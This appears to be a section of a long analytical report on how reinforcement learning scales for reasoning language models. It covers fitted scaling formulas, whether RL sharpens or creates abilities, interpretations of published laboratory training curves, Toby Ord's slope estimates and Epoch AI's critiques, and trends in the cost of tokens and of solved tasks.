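A score can rise because the ceiling is higher or because progress is faster. Li and colleagues point out that it can also rise because the measurement changed, for example through a new test protocol or a larger inference budget. Outsiders who see only the final scores of two models usually can't tell which of the three happened.

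### A formula without a ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a formula with very different implications. They used RL to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They then measured the failure rate L on 500 problems from the same source. For a given model size,

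log L = −k × log C + E

where E is a constant and k measures how efficiently the model learns. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the failure rate by the same factor. If k were 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase would halve the failures. The formula has no ceiling below 100%, because nothing stops L from approaching zero.

The fit was very good (R² above 0.99) for both Qwen2.5 and a second model family, Llama 3. That doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling, because the largest Qwen model solved only about 59% of the problems and the largest Llama model about 50%. The two formulas can give similar predictions in that range but opposite ones about whether a model could reach 99%.

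The value of k rises with model size but levels off:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0 / N)

N is the number of parameters, Kmax is the limit that k approaches, and N0 is the size at which k reaches half of Kmax. The improvement was small beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same modest compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps. The evidence for levelling off comes mainly from the largest models in the family, so the pattern may not hold for much bigger ones.

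Tan and colleagues also found that repeating the same problems up to 25 times did almost no harm, although 100 repetitions led to overfitting. A shortage of problems may therefore slow RL down less than one would expect. But the gains in mathematics carried over poorly to other subjects. Scores on programming and science questions barely moved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. These results give little reason to expect that a model trained to be dependable in mathematics will also be dependable elsewhere.

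### Two games and the choice of measure

Whether a result extrapolates also depends on what the researchers measure. In a Google DeepMind study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. These networks are not language models, so the results apply to reasoning models only by analogy.

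The usual measure in such games is average return, the points an agent collects per game. The researchers compared it with an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Both games are single-player, so they had every pair of agents play the same set of levels and counted the one with more points as the winner. They fitted straight lines to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, with compute on a logarithmic axis, and extrapolated from them.

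At ten times the compute, the Elo prediction was off by about 6 percentage points of win rate in each game. At a hundred times, it was off by about 11 percentage points, and it was too optimistic both times. Predictions based on average return were much worse. In Starpilot, average return fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the small runs. An agent's score doesn't rise smoothly as it learns, because it may improve for a long time without scoring more and then find a new source of points.

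An Elo score doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds. In Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points, which means that an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of the compute on about 80% of levels, but it could do so without finishing any of them. Elo, the measure that extrapolated well, is therefore the less useful one for judging reliability.

Zheng and colleagues also doubt that one scaling law can cover every environment. In Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one as both got more compute, then fell behind again. This happened while the agents were switching from fighting enemies to finding the way into a dungeon. Swapping one skill for another doesn't require a bigger network, and the smaller one could play more games with the same compute.

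### How pre-training affects the gains from RL

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much the result of RL depends on the model it starts from. They used chess because a program can check every move and small models can play reasonably well. They pre-trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and ran RL on chess puzzles. A model got a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

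Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, they arrived at this formula:

success rate = f(pre-training loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref)

The pre-training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next move in games it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens, C the RL compute and Cref a fixed reference amount. The first term sets the level the model reaches with the reference amount of RL compute, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with a lower pre-training loss had a higher success rate after RL, and this relationship grew stronger with more RL (the rank correlation went from −0.93 to −0.99). Models with more pre-training data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

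Shen and colleagues left a ceiling out of the formula because they couldn't measure one. Most of their runs ended before the curve flattened, and they say that a sigmoid's ceiling can't be reliably identified from such runs. This is the same problem as with the two example curves, and it arose even though the study could train dozens of small models.

Experiments in mathematics showed a similar pattern, using a 1-billion-parameter model saved at 14 points during pre-training. Cursor's side experiment for Composer 2 also suggested this pattern. Outsiders therefore can't predict a model's score from a laboratory's RL compute alone. The results also suggest that continuing to pre-train an old base model both raises its starting score and makes later RL more effective.

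The best split between pre-training and RL also changed with the size of the compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. For the larger models, RL hardly improved pass@16, and extra pre-training often helped more.

### New abilities or more dependable ones

The flat pass@16 curves are relevant to a dispute about what RL does to a model. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL-trained models do better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models catch up or overtake them when both get many attempts. As Shen and colleagues summarise the argument, RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers.

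To see how this can happen, suppose that half the problems on a test are moderately hard and half are very hard, and that RL greatly improves the model on the moderately hard ones but makes it stop using a rare approach that sometimes worked on the very hard ones.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on moderate problems | 40% | 90% |
| Success rate on very hard problems | 1% | 0% |
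| Average pass@1 | 20.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@1024 | almost 100% | 50% |
| Average pass^8 (eight successes in a row) | 0.03% | 21.5% |

RL has made the model much worse on pass@1024 but vastly better on pass^8, which is a closer measure of reliability.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) take the sharpening view furthest and call RL "sparse policy selection". They compared four RL-trained models with their base models, token by token, on a mathematics test. Each RL model's top-ranked token differed from its base model's at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model spread its probability over several tokens. At those positions, the RL model's top token ranked about second in the base model on average. When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the RL model's at those positions, the base model matched the RL model's score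 exactly.

That last result is less impressive than it seems because both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement practically forces the base model to write out the RL model's answer. The more important finding is how few disagreements there were. The study also states that RL never promotes a token from outside the base model's top five, but its table shows that this happened at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The upper figure is about one token in an 800-token answer, and a single token can change how the rest of a solution proceeds.

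Their cheap training method is better evidence. It samples 20 attempts at each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solves, then adjusts a small add-on to the model only at positions where the model is uncertain about the next token. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cost about $5 and raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. A full RL run, which they estimate cost $6,300, reached 48.5%. The method is closer to RL than the label "RL-free" suggests, because it weights each attempt with the same advantage formula as GRPO. But it does show that some published RL gains require very little training.

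Akgül and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that a small correction is enough to produce the gains that made reasoning models famous. None of the models they compared scored above 20% on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A small correction may be enough for the early improvement but not for the rest.

The strongest contrary results come from tasks on which the base model rarely succeeds and from longer training. Cheng and colleagues mostly saw the same pattern as Yue and colleagues, especially in mathematics. But on a task called BoxNet, a Qwen model that they had trained only on mathematics improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts, so RL had widened the range of problems the model could solve. According to a summary by Khatri and colleagues, the earlier ProRL study reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model found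 new solution strategies after 16,000 GPU-hours of RL. On the hardest chess puzzles, RL moved correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5% into its top three.

None of these results proves that RL gave a model an ability its base model entirely lacked. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the RL model's answers used an approach that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 answers. Even the BoxNet result can be explained without a new strategy. If RL raises a problem's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%.

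Much of the dispute is therefore about how rare a solution has to be before we call it absent. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so every solution is "already there" in a sense. But a solution that turns up once in a billion attempts is useless, and RL that makes it common has in practice given the model a new ability. RL has done this in other settings, as when the game-playing program AlphaZero learned from self-play without human games to imitate. Training a reasoning model, however, requires a base model that occasionally succeeds, because otherwise there is almost nothing to reward.

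On the sharpening view, RL can still make a model much more reliable, raising its success rate on a task from 40% to 90%, and perhaps to 99%. But it can't help with tasks that the base model practically never solves. If these make up 5% of a class of tasks, the average success rate can't exceed 95% no matter how long RL runs, and the developer would need better pre-training or other new data to raise it further. Sharpening can also make a model consistently wrong. In chess, RL sometimes strengthened the wrong move on hard puzzles, and neither repeated attempts nor majority voting does much to correct an error that the model makes nearly every time.

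If RL also creates abilities, longer training on the right tasks could remove some of those last failures, and a flat curve might only mean that the recipe or the tasks need changing. But new abilities would probably be unreliable at first. Even after improving on BoxNet, the Qwen model still failed nine times out of ten on a single attempt. Either way, a laboratory would need a lot of sharpening to get the model to 99%.

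The evidence so far suggests that short RL runs on mathematics mainly sharpen abilities the base model already has, but also widen its range somewhat where it starts out weak. Whether that balance holds in much longer runs is an open question.

### How frontier training differs

The most obvious difference between these experiments and frontier training is scale. GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs, enough to use 100,000 GPU-hours in one hour. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in these experiments, has about 109 billion total parameters, compared with about a trillion for MAI-Thinking-1. The trend that Tan and colleagues found from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters may well continue, but the disagreement between the sigmoid and the power law shows how much can depend on the unmeasured part of the curve.

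These experiments also cover a much narrower range of tasks than closed laboratories use. Most use mathematics problems or puzzles with a single correct answer that a program can check. Closed laboratories also train on software projects, tool use and open-ended work, and some of their graders are language models that make mistakes. In that training, a scaling curve could flatten because of the grader or the environments, even if the model could still improve.

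Controlled experiments have covered almost no long tasks with tools. Khatri and colleagues capped outputs at 32,000 tokens and left tool use and multi-turn interaction to future studies. The chess experiments give a small hint about how RL might affect such tasks. After RL, the models considered more and better candidate moves, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. If the same holds for agents, RL would improve individual steps sooner than the long plans that connect them.

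Finally, outsiders don't know the closed laboratories' training recipes. In the experiments, switching one layer to 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and outsiders would never see such a change at a closed laboratory. Changing the tasks, base model or output limit during development can also start a new curve with its own ceiling. A score that keeps rising in a straight line may therefore be several such curves joined together, and a score that flattens may only have reached the ceiling of the current recipe.

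## Reading the training curves that laboratories publish

The closed laboratories run RL at scales that no outside experiment approaches, and they have occasionally published curves showing how their models' scores rose during training. Most of these curves come from launch announcements, which used them to show that the method works. Outsiders have since used them to estimate how much further RL can go, which requires much stronger evidence.

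| Date | Model | Measure of success | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 (two charts) | pass@1 on AIME | training compute in one, inference compute in the other |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | accuracy on AIME | training compute, probably RL only |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | pass@1 on Humanity's Last Exam | compute |
| April 2026 | Meta Muse Spark | pass@1 and pass@16 on training tasks, accuracy on held-out tasks | RL steps |

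OpenAI published the o1 charts side by side in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Both have logarithmic compute axes with the numbers removed. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reuses a version of the pair to argue that more RL and more inference compute both help.

OpenAI showed the o3 chart during a livestream. It plots o1 and o3 on the same compute axis, with o3 ending at ten times o1's compute, but the presenters didn't say what kind of compute it was. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* gives a good reason to think it was RL compute alone. The first version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scores around 25% on AIME. A model with so little total compute, including pre-training, would do very badly on that test. The written announcement, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), mentions another order of magnitude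 in both training compute and "inference-time reasoning". So o3 probably used more compute for inference as well as training, and the last part of the curve may reflect both.

For Grok 4, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) plots success on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, with separate labels for attempts without tools, with tools and with extra inference compute. The launch video also showed a bar chart in which Grok 4's RL compute looked about equal to its pre-training compute. Elon Musk spoke less precisely, saying, according to R&D World, that xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3, and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports the second increase as tenfold in RL compute, which is a much smaller claim. If both models used 1 unit of pre-training compute and RL compute rose from 0.1 units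 to 1, the total rose from 1.1 units to 2, or by a factor of 1.8.

xAI also said that it had made its training six times as compute-efficient. Ten times the raw compute could then be worth sixty times as much at the old efficiency, and a curve drawn against raw compute would credit the engineering to scale.

### Ord's reading of the slopes

The best-known argument from these charts is in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. His November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, adds a later copy of the o1 charts in which OpenAI had put relative numbers on the axes. The numbers confirm that each axis covers a factor of about 100.

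That hundredfold increase raises the AIME score from about 20% to about 80% on the inference chart, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase, but only from about 33% to 66% on the training chart, or 16.5 points. The same gain therefore takes roughly twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of inference compute. For example, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute but about 10,000 times the RL compute.

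Ord then looked for the same slopes elsewhere. For inference, he found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also climbed from 20% to 80% on another version of AIME as inference compute increased a hundredfold, and that several OpenAI models had similar slopes on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. For RL, he used the o3 chart, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The agreement with o1 is encouraging, but the two measurements are hardly independent, because OpenAI made both charts, both use AIME, and o1's training supplies three of the four orders of magnitude on the o3 chart.

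His third check compares models at equal inference compute. If RL compute needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, ten times as much RL should be worth √10, or about three times, as much inference. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matches o1's scores at about a third of the inference, as predicted. However, OpenAI's launch page labels its comparison of the two models "cost vs performance", and cost can fall because of cheaper serving as well as shorter reasoning. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on two tests, but OpenAI hasn't said that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, so this result is consistent with the rule but doesn't test it.

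OpenAI's programming results look better for RL. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra RL on programming generated 10,000 candidate solutions per subtask, submitted 50 per problem, and scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that a version of o3 later scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI generated only 1,024 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute. That looks like much more than a threefold reduction in inference compute. However, sampling thousands of separate solutions uses inference compute inefficiently, and o3 may have used more compute on each solution. This version of o3 also had newer training data.

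In his last step, Ord compares RL with the hundredfold jumps in pre-training between GPT generations. He cites two estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, as he estimates, one GPT-sized jump would take about 1,000,000 times the RL compute. This is the least reliable number in the essay, because one of the two estimates comes from a study of board games and any error in the slopes changes the exponent. If RL needed only 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference, the answer would be about 32,000.

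### Why the first increases were almost free

Poor returns didn't matter much at first because RL was such a small part of the bill. Let r be the cost of RL as a fraction of the cost of pre-training. Ten times as much RL then multiplies the total training cost by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL as a share of pre-training (r) | Example | Total cost after ten times the RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ord's illustration for o1 | 1.09 times |
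| 3.8% | R1-Zero, in chip-hours | 1.33 times |
| 10% | Ord's illustration for o3 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | Grok 4, by xAI's account | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | ten times beyond parity | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that by late 2025 companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. He didn't think RL compute had quite reached parity with pre-training compute at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In October he expected a further tenfold increase in RL to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In November he allowed for one or two jumps, from a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

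The two o1 axes also represent very different amounts of money. A commenter on *o1 A Technical Primer* points out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training and stay in business, but not on a single answer. However, the company pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. This is why Ord thinks it matters so much whether the gains come from training or inference.

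His exchange rate gives a rough break-even point. If pre-training costs 1 and RL has also reached 1, ten times the RL costs 9 more. Getting the same improvement from inference means tripling the length of every answer, which adds twice the model's lifetime inference bill. RL is therefore cheaper if that bill would have been above 4.5. The next tenfold increase in RL costs 90 more, so the bill would have to be above 45. RL can therefore still be worthwhile after its cost passes that of pre-training. A company with hundreds of millions of users can justify going further than one with few, but each further tenfold increase needs about ten times as much use to pay for itself.

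### How much of the gain came from thinking longer

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published seventeen days before the essay on slopes, Ord tried to divide the improvement from the first reasoning models into two parts. He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI had tested with several limits on reasoning length, and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

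An outsider can plot the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, draw a line through them, and extend the line back to the number of tokens the older model used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is the gain from training at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
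|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longer reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens. The straight line probably exaggerates the split on the AIME-style test, because the older model scored close to zero, where any real curve has to flatten. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and longer thinking still came out well ahead.

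Epoch AI had used the same data to estimate how much more pre-training would have produced the same improvement. Its researchers fitted a curve of test scores against pre-training compute within a family of models. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute would match the reasoning model's score, then divided that by the amount the ordinary model had used. For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9. Across tests and models, the estimates mostly centred on 10, with a range of 1 to 100 for the Claude models. The researchers call the estimates highly uncertain, because they had few models to fit and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

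Epoch AI attributed roughly half of this tenfold gain to training and half to longer thinking, or a factor of about 3.2 each, since the gains multiply. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off, and counted the whole difference as training. But 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Ord counts the effect of this extra length as thinking, which is one reason he attributes less of the gain to training.

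Unlike a token count, both splits depend on the order in which the gains are counted. RL taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought, so the gain from longer thinking depends on the training. Ord's calculation first counts the gain from training at a fixed length, then the gain from letting the model think for longer. If we instead gave the untrained model 30 times as many tokens and then trained it, we would probably attribute little of the improvement to the tokens and nearly all of it to RL. The split is still useful for working out costs, because a user who wants the full improvement has to pay for the long chains of thought every time.

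### How far the slopes can be trusted

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agreed with much of what Ord had argued, including that when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking, adding more thinking is often more efficient than adding more RL. But it doubted the 10,000 figure, because Ord had read slopes off a few points on axes with missing numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

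The figure is sensitive to the estimated slope. Gaining 60 points requires increasing RL by a factor of 10^(60/s), where s is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. That factor is 10,000 for s = 15, 1,000 for s = 20, and 100 for s = 30. Ord's readings of 16.5 and 15.5 points give about 4,300 and 7,400. Reading by eye is also imprecise. The inference chart tops out near 80%, whereas OpenAI's table gives o1 74.4% on AIME, measured at its maximum inference setting. Errors of this size would change the exact multiplier but not the finding that RL had the shallower slope in 2024.

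Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope comes from an old training recipe. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as standard GRPO did on comparable tests. Doubling OpenAI's slope for RL would make it equal to the slope for inference compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1, when RL was a tiny part of the budget, and companies have since built better and more varied training tasks. This is a good reason not to extend the o1 line into 2026, but any replacement for Ord's number is a guess, because no laboratory has published a newer curve from which outsiders could calculate the slope.

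Ord links the shallow slope to how little information a model gets per FLOP of RL, which he puts at less than a ten-thousandth of what it gets per FLOP of next-token prediction. This can't be the full explanation, because if RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its curve on a logarithmic axis would move right but keep the same slope. The slope gets shallower only if RL becomes less efficient as it goes on.

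Longer attempts could make the score rise more slowly with compute. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of updates so far. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. If the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in updates, it rises by half that amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Developers would also have some control over the slope, since they can limit or penalise length.

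RL and inference compute are also not always interchangeable. Epoch AI notes that more RL lets models do tasks that earlier models could not have done with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks that the evaluation organisation METR uses. On such a task, the older model's score stays near zero however much inference compute it uses, so the gain from RL has no equivalent in inference compute. Ord's comparison works on AIME because o1 could solve some of the problems at every point on both charts. In Ord's favour, Epoch AI adds that the new tasks usually need long outputs, so the cost per use remains, though it expects that cost to fall quickly as the price of a given level of ability drops.

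### Meta's claim about reliability

Of the four sets of curves, only Meta's comes with an explicit claim about reliability. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 both grew log-linearly on the training data, and concludes that RL was improving reliability without reducing the diversity of the model's reasoning. A second chart shows accuracy rising on tasks outside the training set.

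The claim about diversity has some support. If RL had only made the model repeat the approach it already used most, pass@16 might have stalled or fallen while pass@1 rose, as in some of the small-scale experiments. But Meta measured pass@16 on training tasks, and a model can learn to solve those tasks without becoming more versatile. The held-out chart, as Meta describes it, shows only accuracy.

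The part about reliability needs a measure that Meta didn't report. Consider two models with the same results on both of its measures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90% solved with probability 0.8, 10% never solved | 60% always solved, 30% solved with probability 0.4, 10% never solved |
| pass@1 | 72% | 72% |
| pass@16 | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 15% | 60% |

Model B is dependable on most of its tasks and model A on none of them, yet they would appear at the same point on both of Meta's curves. A rising pass@1 does raise the minimum possible average pass^8, which is pass@1 to the eighth power if attempts are independent, but at a pass@1 of 72% that minimum is only about 7%. Meta could easily have settled the matter by using the same 16 attempts per task to report how often the model solved a task every time, as well as how often it solved one at least once.

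The horizontal axis has the same problem as Microsoft's, because a step isn't a fixed amount of compute. For Muse Spark, the compute per step may even have fallen for a while. Meta penalises long thinking during RL, and on tests such as AIME the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then began to lengthen its reasoning again. Meta calls the gains "smooth" and "predictable", but without the compute per step, outsiders can't calculate how much compute the next ten points would take or compare the slope with o1's.

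### The slowdown Ord expects

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord wrote that his predictions were "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Someone had asked him in February 2026 whether steady progress through the end of the year would be evidence of a new source of improvement. He replied that he expected a bit of a slowdown that year, though not necessarily much. He thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that, since OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a run about that much larger. New data centres were also about to add a lot of compute.

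The broadest available measure of what followed is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the index can keep rising after models have mastered the easier ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores o1 at 142.3 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) scores that model at 167. The best score therefore rose 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or about 16 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis with data up to 1 September 2026, just before Astra's release, puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and neither figure shows a slowdown.

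That is weak evidence against Ord's expectation for 2026, which was mild, and it comes too early to test his expectation for 2027. We can also infer very little from it about the returns to RL, because his argument concerns what happens when RL compute grows and everything else stays the same, and almost everything else changed. OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest so far. Kourabi and Patel wrote that the company had also fixed its problems with pre-training, which would make pre-training a source of gains again. Meta says its new pre-training recipe can match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Both Meta and xAI now offer modes in which several agents work on a question in parallel, which uses more inference compute.

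With that many causes, the same 16 points a year could mean that RL has nearly stopped producing gains and pre-training now drives progress, or that better tasks have made RL far more productive than it was for o1. The index also doesn't hold cost constant. Ord's main worry is that further gains will require ever more inference, but a model that scores higher by thinking ten times as long would still raise the index. He pointed out in the thread that METR's measurements might keep rising for this reason.

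A laboratory could separate most of these effects by testing saved versions from a single RL run at several thinking lengths and plotting their success against both training and test-time compute. The o1 charts each vary only one kind of compute. Varying both would show whether RL raises the score at a fixed thinking length, whether it changes how much the model gains from thinking longer, and where each effect stops. If the laboratory also repeated every task enough times to calculate pass^k, the results would show whether either kind of compute was removing the last failures.

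## What a token, a task and a correct answer cost

Closed laboratories seldom publish how their models' success rises with compute, but they do publish prices. Anyone can work out what a model's test score costs by multiplying its price per token by the number of tokens it uses. Some of these calculations show costs falling quickly and others show them rising, mostly because they measure different costs.

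The price per token is what a company charges for a unit of text. The cost per attempt is that price multiplied by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. The cost per successful task also includes the failures:

cost per successful task = cost per attempt / success rate

The cost of the best available result is what users pay for the strongest model at its most thorough setting. In the invented example below, this cost rises while the first quantity falls.

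| | Last year's best model | This year's cheap model | This year's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.02 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per successful task | $0.20 | $0.04 | $1.25 |

The price per token has fallen fivefold, and so has the cost of matching last year's success rate. But someone who always uses the best model now pays ten times as much per attempt and about six times as much per success.

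The formula assumes that users can spot failures for free and try again. Suppose instead that a person has to check every attempt, at $5 per check. A success then costs (0.02 + 5) / 0.5 = $10.04 with the cheap model and (1 + 5) / 0.8 = $7.50 with the best one. When checking is expensive, it can be worth paying fifty times as much per attempt for a more reliable model.

Companies charge different rates per token for new input, cached input (text the model has already processed and can reload) and output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, breaks down the bill at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. At low thinking effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. These shares imply that an output token costs about fifty times as much as a cached one, so an average price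 per token is a poor guide to an agent's bill.

### A fixed score gets cheaper

The early estimates tracked token prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) summarises the results as a yearly fall of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. These figures probably exaggerate the savings, because reasoning models use far more tokens per answer than the models they replaced. Epoch AI has since said that the series isn't ideal evidence, partly for this reason and partly because developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

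Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole test runs instead. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main results exclude any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. For the remaining models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on an AIME-style test. It fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a rise of about 50% to a 32-fold fall.

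In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found an even faster fall. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and game puzzles since 2023. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. It fell by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reached a given level of performance, and by 32% a quarter (less than fivefold a year) two years later.

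Their most striking example also shows how much a company's pricing can affect such a series. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached it less than 18 months later at $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. (Pplware dates o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so the example may be about that model.) OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* gives the new output price as $1.20 per million tokens, so $0.0004 buys about 330 tokens. Before the cut, it would have bought about 67, so the estimate probably uses the new price. If so, a factor of five in the fall came from a single pricing decision.

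The number of tokens can matter more than their price. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold, after accounting for the different token prices. Since the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year (3^(12/8)). The price per token rose while the cost of the result fell, the reverse of what happened with the best model in the invented example. The comparison covers only two models from one company, at a score where they still fail most of the problems.

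Zhu's estimate is much lower than the others because it measures something broader. It covers the posted prices of all the benchmarked models on sale, whereas the other series follow the cheapest. Zhu first combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number per model, then fitted

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The price of a given level of capability, estimated from the month effects, fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The posted prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead sell a better one at a similar price.

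This result depends heavily on the time window.

| Window | Fall per year at equal capability |
|---|---|
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 52% |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| February 2025 to July 2026 | 35% |
| January to July 2026 | none detected |

The first version of the study, from August 2026, used the longest window. Zhu later dropped the final month because its prices came from live web pages, while all the earlier ones came from archived copies. The median change for models priced in both July and August was zero, so the apparent fall in August came from the change of source. Half of the remaining decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data lowers the yearly fall from 40% to 29% but barely changes the models' ranking.

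Zhu also withdrew the first version's finding on the cost per completed task. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to all earlier months. The revised estimates don't show whether the cost rose or fell.

| Series | What it tracks | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | price per token at equal performance | 9-fold to 900-fold fall |
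| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a test run at a fixed score | roughly 5- to 10-fold fall |
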